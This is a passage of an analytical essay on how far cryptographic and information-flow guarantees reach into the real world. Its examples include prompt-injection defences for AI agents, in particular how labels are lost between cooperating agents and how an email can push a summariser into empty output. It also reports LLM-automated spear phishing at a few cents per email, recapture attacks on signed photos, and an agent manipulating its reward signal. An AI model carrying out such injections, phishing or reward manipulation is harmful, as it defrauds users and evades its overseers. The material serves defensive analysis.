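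CaMeL lowers task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran it with five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop can still be large. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 AgentDojo attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the looser system that the paper proposes completed 59.

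Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to flow rules. In practice, an agent without them has to ask a person before every consequential action, and people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. In their tests, an ordinary agent using the model o3-mini finished 24.3% of tasks without asking anyone, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%, largely because its planning model has access to the policies and can plan around them.

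Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted text. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues considered a similar option for declassifying private data but rejected it because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so they left each case to a person.

### How far the guarantee reaches

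In Jackson's terms, the payment rule is a specification *S*, and the requirement *R* is that a stranger's text never determines where the user's money goes. The domain knowledge *K* that connects them is fairly short. The labels must be right, and the payment tool must pay the account it receives as "recipient". Engineers can check most of this by examining software, so the rule does secure something people care about in the world.

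The labels are the weakest part of *K*. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but the designer of a real system has no list of the fields attackers will use. Labels can also get lost. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that several agents can each run CaMeL correctly and still be insecure together, because each agent treats its caller as its user. Text that one agent marked as untrusted then reaches the next as a trusted instruction. They fix this by sending such text through a separate channel with its labels attached. Across the five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and none with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the benchmark may be too easy for the newest models.

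Correct labels do not help when the user wants the agent to act on untrusted text. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the recipient has to come from the file. A strict policy blocks the payment, but an exception for bills would also allow forged ones, because genuine and forged bills arrive by the same route and carry the same labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that four independently designed systems left much the same few cases unresolved, including a payment directed by a document, and interprets these cases as the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences. That seems right, because the two bills differ in whether the user owes the money, which the labels do not record.

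Flow rules also don't restrict the content of permitted messages. Costa and colleagues point out that an email can manipulate the second model into writing an empty summary, which the agent will deliver to the right person. Kolluri and colleagues exclude invented facts and misunderstood requests from their guarantee, and these errors can occur without an attacker. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked for a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the model judged by the amounts, decided a large one was suspicious and changed the password. This broke no flow rule, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

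Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a pharmacist's email for her father. The agent sends him "take ten tablets", which is too many of the stronger kind he has. The message still passes every label check because he is a trusted recipient and is allowed to read it. To block it, the policy would need something like the harm predicate that Villa and colleagues assume. The user's own instructions get even less scrutiny, because FIDES and CaMeL both treat the user as trusted. If a fraudster persuades her by phone to pay a new account, the agent receives the account number with the most trusted label.

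## Deceiving people while the cryptography holds (from 2000)

A fraudster who can persuade the user directly doesn't need to get past labels or encryption. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Schneier (2000) described three kinds of attack, a division he took from an essay by Martin Libicki on the future of warfare. Physical attacks damage computers and wires. Syntactic attacks exploit the way machines operate, for instance through a bug in a program or a weakness in a cipher. Semantic attacks, like the fraudster's, "target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content". Schneier predicted that semantic attacks would soon be the most serious.

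His main example was weeks old. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, had bet that shares in Emulex, a Californian technology company, would fall. They rose, and by 24 August 2000 he was $97,000 behind. That evening he emailed Internet Wire, a distributor of press releases where he had recently worked, pretending to act for Emulex. He attached a release announcing that the chief executive had resigned, regulators were investigating the accounts, and a reported profit would be restated as a loss. Internet Wire issued it the next morning without checking it.

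According to a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2000), a news service repeated the story at 10:13 and Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29. Schneier wrote that the shares fell from $113 to $43, but $113 was the previous day's price. In the 16 minutes before the halt, they fell from $103.94 to $43.00, erasing $2.2 billion of market value, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). The shares closed at $105.75 after the hoax was exposed. Jakob made about $241,000 and went to prison for 44 months.

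Schneier warned against dismissing such attacks as something digital signatures and authentication would fix. That seems too pessimistic for Emulex, because Jakob's email would have failed if Internet Wire had accepted only releases signed with a key it already knew to be the company's. But a signature would not have stopped a real Emulex executive from lying. Once the price had fallen, it also would not have helped the investors who, according to Schneier, lost the most. They had preprogrammed sell orders, and their computers sold in response to a real drop in price.

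### What a signature proves

To sign a document digitally, Alice's computer combines it with her private key, and anyone can check the result with her public key. In the standard security game for signatures, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest published in 1988, the adversary may choose any documents and receive Alice's signatures on them. It wins only by producing a valid signature on a document she never signed.

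Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram, November 15, 2000*, argued that "signature" was the wrong word for a digital signature. A signature on paper is evidence that Alice held the document and agreed to it, whereas a digital signature proves that her private key was present in some computer when that computer did the calculation. A rogue program could display one document and sign another, and Alice could then truthfully tell a court that she had never seen what she signed. Checking the result on the same computer would not help, since the program could falsify the check too. Schneier's remedy was a small trusted device with its own screen and keyboard.

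Wayner (2000) replied on a cryptography mailing list that Schneier had listed real problems but thrown "the baby out with the bathwater". But Schneier had conceded that signatures are useful when little money is at stake, or when it is enough to know which computer signed. Neither condition held in the most expensive case so far.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that required several people to sign each transfer. The signers used a website run by another company, Safe, to prepare transactions. The thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and added malicious code to the website that ran only for the wallets they were targeting.

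Bybit's staff set up a routine transfer to another of the exchange's own wallets. The website displayed that transfer but sent the signers' devices a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the thieves had written. The signers approved it, and the thieves could then empty the wallet without further signatures.

All the signatures were valid, and none was forged. The thieves would not have won the 1988 game, because it lets the adversary request signatures on any documents and doesn't count those as forgeries. That rule makes the definition stronger, since a scheme must resist forgery even by someone with this power. But it also means that the definition doesn't cover tricking the signer into signing a ruinous document.

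The signers had separate devices with their own screens, much as Schneier had recommended. But the screens showed technical data that few people could have recognised as an order to hand over the wallet. An accurate display is not enough if its reader can't work out the consequences. To warn signers when a transaction would give away everything, a device would need a model of what transactions do to the wallet. A cruder rule that allowed only plain transfers to addresses on a fixed list might have been enough at Bybit. That rule is bit-level and a device can enforce it, but someone still has to make sure that the addresses belong to Bybit.

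### A secure connection to a thief

Phishing uses false messages and websites to get people to hand over passwords or other secrets. When a browser opens a secure page, the site presents a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority attests that a public key belongs to a particular name. The browser checks that this name matches the address it opened, then sets up an encrypted channel. Under the usual assumptions, nobody without the site's private key can impersonate that address, and nobody outside the channel can read or alter what passes through it.

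Suppose a fraudster registers www.bankofthevvest.com, with two *v*s in place of the *w* in "west", and obtains a certificate for it. This is easy, because a basic certificate requires only proof that the applicant controls the address. When a customer visits the site, her connection satisfies the security definitions. Her browser has correctly identified bankofthevvest.com, and no eavesdropper can read the password she sends to the fraudster. But the protocol doesn't check whether her bank owns the address, so she has to check that herself.

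Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, tested how well people do this. They showed 22 students and university staff a series of websites and asked which were fake, so the participants were more alert than people usually are. On 19 sites, participants averaged 11.6 correct answers, while guessing at random would average 9.5. A copy of the Bank of the West's site at the double-*v* address fooled 20 of the 22. Of the other two, one noticed the two *v*s and one noticed an old date on the page.

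The five participants who judged the sites by the pages alone, and never looked at the address bar, got the five lowest scores, between 6 and 9. A fraudster can copy a page exactly, so they could not tell such a copy from the original, just as a referee cannot distinguish two worlds that produce the same transcript. Some people said they trusted the fake bank partly because it had an animated bear, which they thought would take a lot of effort to copy.

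Genuine security information could also mislead people. Six participants clicked the logo of VeriSign, a certificate authority, on the fake page. This opened a secure page on VeriSign's own site, which correctly confirmed the real bank's certificate. The participants took this as confirmation that the site they were on was genuine. Seventeen of the 22 participants also judged a real page from the stockbroker E*Trade to be fake. That page had a plain design and an unfamiliar address.

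The study had only 22 participants, so its percentages are rough, and browsers have changed since. The mistakes are still informative because most of them were about what a correct signal referred to.

### Personal letters at three cents each

Personalised phishing used to take a criminal's time. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested automating it in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent fake phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. For some staff, a program searched the web for their email addresses, and language models turned the results into a profile and then an email. A security researcher wrote personalised emails to 100 others, with five minutes for research and two for writing for each. Everyone else got a generic email written by a person or a model.

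| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the AI's personalised emails, but that figure includes emails that never arrived.)

The researcher was more convincing than the AI but worked about 29 minutes per click. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, and the whole batch needed a budget of $150, or less than 50 cents per click.

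Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate, but their comparison somewhat overstates the effect. Only people with information about them online could get a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. About 600 people with online information also got generic emails, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the subgroup. The click rate for personalised emails seems to have been somewhat less than double theirs.

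In a smaller experiment, phishing emails written by AI did as well as those written by human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for AI emails produced with human help. Each group had only about 25 people, so one person changes a rate by about four points, and the true rates for AI and human experts could still differ by a fair amount.

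Czybik and colleagues deliberately used modest models that ran on their own machines. *AI Goes Phishing*, an account by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, predicts higher click rates with stronger models and with people who have had no warning. But the university's spam filter was set to let every email through, an advantage real attackers don't have.

### People as parts of the protocol

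A protocol specifies which messages computers send and how they respond to the ones they receive. In *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), the security engineer Carl Ellison proposed including people too, and called the result a ceremony. Its nodes are people and computers, and its channels include screens, keyboards, conversations and objects that people hand to each other. The designer therefore has to analyse an instruction such as "check that this is your bank" as a step in the ceremony. A secure ceremony has to withstand attempts to trick people as well as ordinary attacks, and Ellison pointed out that some secure protocols lead to ceremonies that nobody can make secure.

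Logging in to a bank with a password might go like this:

1. The site sends its certificate, and the browser checks it.
2. The browser displays the site's address.
3. The customer compares the address with the one she remembers for her bank.
4. If they match, she types her password.

It is easy to prove that a false site never gets the password as long as the customer remembers the right address and always carries out steps 3 and 4 correctly. Most participants in the 2006 experiment did not behave that way.

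A more realistic model would let the customer make mistakes with some probability. But people make mistakes far more often than the negligible failure rates that cryptographers require. Suppose each recipient of a phishing email clicks with probability 1.8%, independently of the others. If a fraudster emails 250 people, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.982²⁵⁰, or about 99%.

It is also unclear which probability belongs in the model. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed ten simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, sent to 19,789 employees over eight months. A fake notice about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, and one about vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%. Because the attacker chooses the email, a system designer would need the click rate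 for the most tempting email anyone will think of, but an experiment can only measure the rates for emails the researchers thought of.

An engineer can reprogram a computer that handles a step badly. The nearest equivalent for people is training, which the hospital system tested by randomly assigning employees to five groups. Employees in four of the groups who clicked on a link got a training page, which was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and either static or interactive. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

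The trained groups' failure rate, averaged over the ten emails, was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once. How recently someone had completed the compulsory annual security course made no difference.

One reason is that few people received much training. In a typical month about 10% of employees clicked, and only they saw a training page. More than half of these visits ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues caution that people who finish a course may be more careful to begin with. Better training might still work, but the training that organisations commonly buy barely changes step 3.

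### Passkeys take the comparison away from the customer

The other option is to remove step 3. Passkeys, which Apple and Google brought to phones in 2022, do this by having software compare the addresses.

When a customer sets up a passkey with her bank, her device creates a pair of keys. The bank stores the public key, and the device keeps the private key, filed under the bank's address. At each login the bank sends a fresh random number, called a challenge. The browser passes it to the device along with the address of the open page, and the device looks for a key filed under that address. If it finds one, the customer confirms with a fingerprint or a PIN, and the device signs both the challenge and the address. The bank accepts the login only if the signature is valid and the address is its own.

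The device finds no key for bankofthevvest.com because "vv" and "w" are different strings, however similar they look. The fraudster could fetch a fresh challenge from the real bank and pass it on. Relaying works well against six-digit codes that people type in. But the browser blocks one site from requesting a signature for another's address, so the fraudster gets nothing the bank would accept, even if the animated bear has completely convinced the customer.

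Schneier had predicted that any solution to semantic attacks would "have to target the people problem, not the math problem". In *Are you sophisticated enough to recognize an Internet scam?* (2003), he applied this view to fake PayPal emails that asked for passwords, and recommended education, experience and scepticism. He seems to have been wrong about logins, since the training at the hospital system achieved little, while passkeys solve most of the problem with ordinary digital signatures.

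They can do so because the fact that matters can be checked by comparing bits. "This is the site where I opened my account" is a claim about the world, but for nearly all purposes it is true exactly when the address on the screen matches the address on file. In Jackson's terms, the domain knowledge *K* is short. The customer must have created the passkey at the real bank, the bank must keep control of its address, and the browser and device must work as specified. The bank must also not let a persuasive caller reset the account by telephone.

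Even then, a passkey vouches only for the address. Bybit's signers were using Safe's real website, and a passkey would have confirmed it.

### Payments that the customer approves

In authorised push payment fraud, the fraudster persuades the account holder to make the payment. Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication, reports that British customers lost £576.4 million this way in 2025, 19% more than the year before. Losses from unauthorised payments fell 5%, to £703.4 million.

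The pattern in the rest of Europe is similar. EU law requires banks to check a customer's identity in two independent ways for many payments, for instance with a password and a phone. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* concludes that this has helped, especially with card payments. But manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of the €2.5 billion in fraudulent bank transfers in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of all losses from fraudulent transfers. Transfers with the extra check had a higher fraud rate than those without it, probably because banks apply the check to larger and riskier payments.

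A passkey does not help here, because the real customer logs in to the real bank. One could have her device sign the amount and the recipient too, and European rules already require the approval code for an online payment to be tied to both. This would stop a rogue program from changing the payment behind her back, as the altered website did at Bybit. But the victim of an investment scam sees the correct amount and the correct recipient, and she approves them. Her mistake is about what the recipient will do with the money. No earlier record exists that a device could compare this with, whereas for a login the device had the bank's address on file. (Formal definitions of deception try to describe such mistaken beliefs directly.)

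Recent changes in scam losses fit this explanation. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body of British banks, records the lowest losses yet from fraudsters posing as others, such as a supplier, a chief executive or the police. Losses from false goods, investments and romances were the highest yet. British banks now partly check who a recipient is by comparing the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. They have much less information for detecting fraud when the recipient gives a real name and makes a false promise. UK Finance credits the improvement to prevention and customer education more generally, so the name check may be only part of the reason.

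British banks must now repay many fraud victims, and they reimbursed 88% of the losses covered by the rules in the first year. Reimbursement moves the loss from the customer to the bank, while the fraudster keeps the money.

Banks can also gather more evidence about the circumstances of a payment. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work came back to their bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The first payments had gone through a card machine with the customers' own card and PIN, and an honest roofer's bill would have produced the same kind of record. A suspicious staff member called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van. The company had cold-called the customers, pressed them hard and given them no contract.

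The call was part of the Banking Protocol, a scheme that trains branch staff to recognise the signs of this kind of fraud. The scheme prevented losses of £58.8 million in 2025, about a tenth of what customers lost to authorised fraud that year. Two thirds of authorised fraud begins online, where bank staff usually don't meet the customer in person.

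## Signed recordings and the truth of what they show (from 2002)

A bank that doubts a roofer's bill could ask for a photograph of the finished gutters. But a digital photograph is another bit string, and software can produce a convincing one of gutters nobody has touched. Camera makers have responded with cameras that sign their pictures. These signatures are hard to forge, but they have a weakness already known from disputes about film piracy.

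### The analog hole

An encrypted film has to be decrypted before an audience can watch it, and anyone watching can then point a camera at the screen and make an unprotected copy. This gap became known as the analog hole because the film reaches the audience as light and sound, which are analog signals and carry no encryption. The MPAA (2002), the Hollywood studios' trade body, reported to the US Senate on its three goals for protecting content, the second of which was closing the hole.

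The studios had no physical way to stop light from being recorded, so they needed rules for the devices that record it. Critics quoted in the Politech mailing-list post *Hollywood Wants to Plug the "Analog Hole"* accused them of trying to lock away general-purpose technology. A bill introduced in December 2005 would have required devices that digitise analog video to preserve its copy protection, but Congress never passed it.

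The hole that lets people copy a film by recording the screen also lets them pass off a false scene to a news editor. If someone displays a fake picture on a good television and photographs it with a signing camera, the camera will sign the result. Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, call this a recapture attack. In one of their examples, an attacker edits a wallet out of a photograph, displays the edited version on a television and photographs the screen. The new picture has a genuine camera signature even though the wallet has been removed.

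Recapture also makes fakes harder to detect by other means. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misinformation in images, explains that editing software leaves faint statistical traces in a picture and that photographing a screen can destroy them. The new picture is also a real camera image, so it has all the normal properties of one.

### From the lens to the viewer

Most signing cameras follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Provenance is the record of where a file came from and how it was changed. Suppose a journalist photographs a flooded street. Under the specification published by C2PA (2026), the process goes roughly like this:

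1. The camera already holds a private key, along with a certificate that identifies the key's holder.
2. When the journalist takes the picture, the camera computes its hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the file. Changing one pixel almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.
3. The camera writes a series of statements, called assertions. They include the hash, a small copy of the picture and details such as the camera model and location.
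4. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the camera stores in the picture file.
5. If an editor brightens the picture, the editing software can add a second manifest, which describes the change, contains a new hash and refers back to the first manifest.
6. A reader's software checks the latest signature, looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones, recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one.

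Suppose someone edits a boat into the recording of the flood. If they leave the manifest alone, the hashes no longer match. If they also replace the hash, the signature becomes invalid, and making a new one requires a key that the reader's software accepts.

For privacy, Google's Pixel 10 phone gives every picture its own key and certificate, because reusing one key would let anyone tell that two pictures came from the same phone (Google, 2025).

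### What a successful check means

Under C2PA's principles, the specification "SHOULD NOT provide value judgments" about whether provenance data is good or bad. It should only verify that the assertions belong to the file, have the right form and are free from tampering. Its glossary defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that one can cryptographically verify have not been tampered with. By that definition, a signed photograph of a television showing a flooded street can be authentic even if the street never flooded, though most readers would take "authentic" to mean that it did.

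Researchers at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, make the same distinction. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) says that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true" and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) applies this distinction to the assertions too. A valid signature shows which key signed the assertions and that nobody has changed them since. If the camera's clock is a year slow, the recorded date will be wrong but the signature will still be valid.

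A true assertion can still mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to alter an insignificant detail in a genuine news photograph. The tool truthfully records that AI modified part of the picture, but a website that shortens this to "AI-modified" gives people a reason to dismiss a real event. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit is, ideally next to a small copy of the original, so that readers can judge whether it matters.

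### Proving that an edit was harmless

Editing is a technical problem because even an honest crop changes the picture's hash. Under C2PA, the editing software signs a new manifest, and the reader has to trust that the software described the change correctly. The reader could check the crop against the original, but the newspaper may have cropped the picture to hide a bystander's face.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, can solve this. They convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Let *x* be the original picture, *s* the camera's signature on its hash, and *y* the published picture. The newspaper proves this statement:

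There are an *x* and an *s* such that *s* is a valid signature on the hash of *x*, and *y* is a crop of *x*.

The reader sees *y*, the camera's public key and the proof, but not *x*. To make the proof, the newspaper's software typically turns the calculation (hashing, checking the signature and cropping) into a long list of equations. The software then commits to a solution that it can't change afterwards, and answers random checks on that solution. If the solution fails any equation, the checks will catch the failure except with negligible probability. Random masking keeps the answers from revealing the hidden pixels.

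The same method works for resizing, blurring or any other edit a program can compute, and for several edits in a row. The reader no longer has to trust the editing software. But the proof begins with *x*, and it is just as valid if *x* is a photograph of a television.

Someone also has to choose which edits to permit. Most people would permit cropping, but a crop can remove the fire engine that is pumping water into the street for a drill. C2PA's glossary calls a change that alters the intent or meaning of content an "editorial transformation". A proof can establish that *y* is a crop of *x*, but whether the crop changed the meaning is a world-level question.

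### The pug in the aeroplane

In August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6III camera that supported a C2PA-compatible signing service. The service was aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. The function was still in beta, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the Nikon Z6III would sign pictures it shouldn't. Its multiple exposure mode combines several shots into one picture, and the camera would sign the result even if one of the shots came from a camera without the signing function. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then used AI to make a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw file format and got the camera to sign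 an exact digital copy.

In a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), Nikon confirmed "an issue" and suspended the service while it worked on the problem. The suspension only stopped people from installing new certificates, so cameras that already had one could keep signing. Nikon then confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported.

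Revocation helps only if the reader's software checks for it. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested this with a picture signed using Horshack's method. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA had made this check optional to protect privacy, because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at.

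Golaszewski and colleagues also found that the Pixel 10 Pro left location data outside the protected part of the file. They changed the location in a picture, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They concluded that C2PA's specifications do not achieve even their two stated security goals, which are to detect tampering with the manifest and with the protected parts of the file. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

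These are serious faults, but engineers can fix them without knowing what the pictures show. In Jackson's terms, the domain knowledge *K* for a signing camera includes "the camera signs only what its own sensor recorded". That was false of the Z6III, and better firmware can make it true, but a recapture attack works even when it is true.

### Telling a screen from a scene

People are poor at spotting recaptures. Liu and colleagues showed 43 students 16 photographs, half of them photographs of images on a large television, and asked them to identify the recaptures. Although the students knew that some were recaptures, their accuracy averaged 50.15%, about the same as guessing.

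A depth sensor does better, because a television is flat. The sensor sends out light and measures how long it takes to return from each part of the scene. Walls and floors are flat too, so Liu and colleagues compare the sensor's depth map with one that an AI model estimates from the picture. In a photograph of a wall, both maps are flat. In a photograph of a television showing a street, the model's map shows several metres of depth where the sensor's map is flat, and the software marks that area in red.

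Liu and colleagues tested the method on 78 recaptures, made with televisions, a projector and cardboard cut-outs, and on 44 ordinary scenes. An iPhone 14 Pro detected 94.81% of the recaptures. A Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, which has a different kind of sensor, detected 74.03% and gave false alarms on 17.78% of the ordinary scenes. The paper reports a false alarm rate of 0.02% for the iPhone, which is probably a mistake for 2%, since one false alarm in 44 scenes would be 2.3%.

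These rates would be more useful to an editor examining one suspicious picture than to a website that checks every picture. Suppose one signed photograph in a thousand is a recapture. Among 100,000 photographs, the iPhone would detect about 95 of the 100 recaptures but, at a 2% false-alarm rate, would also wrongly flag about 2,000 other photographs, so fewer than one warning in twenty would be correct.

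The method also has limits. Its sensors reach only about eight metres, and a detailed life-size model would pass because it has the right depth. The method also can't detect a photo of a screen showing a contract with altered figures, because a real contract is as flat as the screen.

Sony already sells depth checks to news organisations through its *Camera Authenticity Solution*. Sony says that a signature alone cannot show whether a camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject or a picture on a high-definition monitor. Its cameras record depth through the same lens as the picture, which makes it harder to use one scene for the picture and another for the depth reading. Sony calls the check highly accurate but gives no error rates.

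Other researchers look for traces of the screen in the picture itself, such as the wavy patterns that appear when the grids of a display and a sensor overlap. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) reports 98.89% accuracy with this approach, but notes difficulty with high-quality recaptures from modern OLED displays. Its aim is to stop people from photographing a private message on a screen and forwarding the picture, which is closer to the studios' original purpose.

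An attacker can avoid all these checks by staging the scene. Actors lying in a real street have the right depth and leave no screen patterns. They differ from casualties in how they came to be there, which no sensor in the camera records. A genuine photograph with a false caption also passes, because the signature covers the pixels and not the caption. Someone can post a signed photograph of a flood in one town as a flood in another.

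### Signing in 2026

Cameras that sign photographs have spread quickly since Leica sold the first consumer model in October 2023. By May 2026, Sony listed ten such models. Canon, Nikon and Google have also built the C2PA standard into devices, and TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. From January 2028, California will require makers of new cameras and phones sold there to let users record provenance.

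Most pictures still reach people without a manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the system is opt-in and that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip the data. Young and colleagues suggest watermarking the pixels with a hidden pointer to a stored copy of the manifest, so that software can recover it. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to preserve such data where technically feasible.

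People can therefore infer almost nothing about a picture from a missing manifest. They may find this harder to remember as signing spreads. Young and colleagues expect readers to grow more sceptical of unsigned pictures, which could hurt people who film atrocities on whatever phone they have.

### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

The same difficulty arises when programs pay out money based on real events. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement by running the same calculations on the same data. A smart contract is a program stored on it that can hold money and pay it out automatically. Since every computer has to reach the same result, the program can use only data already on the ledger. It can check that Ann signed a payment, but not that it rained in Warsaw. An outside reporter, called an oracle, has to report the rain, and the program pays according to that report.

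A signature on a report shows who sent it, but the reporter can still be mistaken or bribed. A contract can reduce this risk by collecting answers from several reporters, each of whom loses a deposit if the others disagree. Each reporter then has a reason to give the answer they expect from the others, which is usually the truth when the question is clear.

In 2025, the betting site Polymarket took bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would be photographed or filmed wearing a suit between 22 May and 30 June. Under the rules, a consensus of credible reporting would decide the answer. In June, he appeared in a dark jacket with matching trousers and a collared shirt. Bets worth over $160 million depended on the definition of "suit", according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*.

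The Defiant reported that the BBC and Reuters had called the outfit a suit, while some bettors thought it was not formal enough. Polymarket sends disputes to UMA, an oracle whose users vote on the answer. UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. The bettors also disagreed about what the question was. In a comment quoted by DL News, one UMA member told others that under the rules the question was what the media believed, so the voters' own opinions about tailoring were irrelevant. The vote still went to "No".

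Everyone had already seen the jacket Zelensky wore, so a signed photograph with a depth map and a verified time would only have shown it again. The program also worked correctly, since it paid out according to the answer it received. Instead of defining "suit", the rules relied on a consensus of news reports, but someone still had to decide what counted as a consensus.

### How far a signature reaches

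Signatures do support some claims about the world. Each claim in this table is stronger than the one above it and depends on additional assumptions, which are trusted in the engineers' sense.

| Claim about the flood picture | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Someone used this key to sign this file | Nobody can forge signatures |
| This camera signed it | The certificate is right, and the key never left the camera |
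| The sensor recorded this image | The camera signs only what its own sensor recorded |
| A three-dimensional scene was in front of the lens | The depth check works, and nobody built a model |
| This street flooded | Nobody staged the scene, and the picture shows this street |

The first claim is nearly as certain as the mathematics. Engineers can establish the second and third by examining devices, though Young and colleagues warn that a conventional offline camera needs secure hardware before its records deserve much confidence. The last claim depends on facts about people and places that inspecting the camera cannot reveal.

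A time-stamping authority can sign a statement that it received a signature at noon on 3 May. This proves that the signature existed by then, but not when it was made, because the authority would also stamp an old signature. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace a C2PA time-stamp without detection, because nothing in the camera's signed data refers to it. Checking tools then display the new date without noting that it may not be the original, so a recording of last year's flood could be passed off as one made today.

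The modest claims can still settle real disputes. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against the charge that a real picture is fake. If the mayor dismisses the flood photograph as AI-generated, the newspaper can show that a particular camera signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The newspaper will probably need the journalist to show that the camera was in the mayor's town.

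## Goals that refer to the world from inside a program (from 2011)

An editor who doubts a signed photograph of a flood can send someone to look at the street. An AI system assigned to keep the street dry has only its sensor data and the model it has built to explain that data, so its designers have to define the goal in terms of one or the other. If they use the data, a picture of a dry street in front of the camera satisfies the goal. To use the model, they need to know which part of it represents the street, and the model may change.

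### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagined an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined the goal in terms of moving atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it is no longer obvious which states satisfy the goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment.

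Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its environment. Any reward signal is only a proxy for what happens there, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

He proposed translating the goal instead. Suppose *U* gives a value to every state of the old model. A map φ gives each state *s* of the new model a probability distribution over old states *t*, and the value of *s* is the average

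*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*t*, given *s*) × *U*(*t*).

To choose φ, de Blanc looked for the map that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible, regardless of what their states are called. One can translate a new state into the old model, take an action there, translate the result back with a second map, and compare it with the new model's prediction. One can also compare the sensor readings that the two models predict. The penalty for each mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the model's own probability for an outcome and *q* is the probability obtained through the translation. The penalty is zero if the two probabilities always agree and infinite if the translation rules out a possible outcome.

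De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, its sensor tells it whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search program produced this translation, after rounding:

| Square in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Value |
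|---|---|---|
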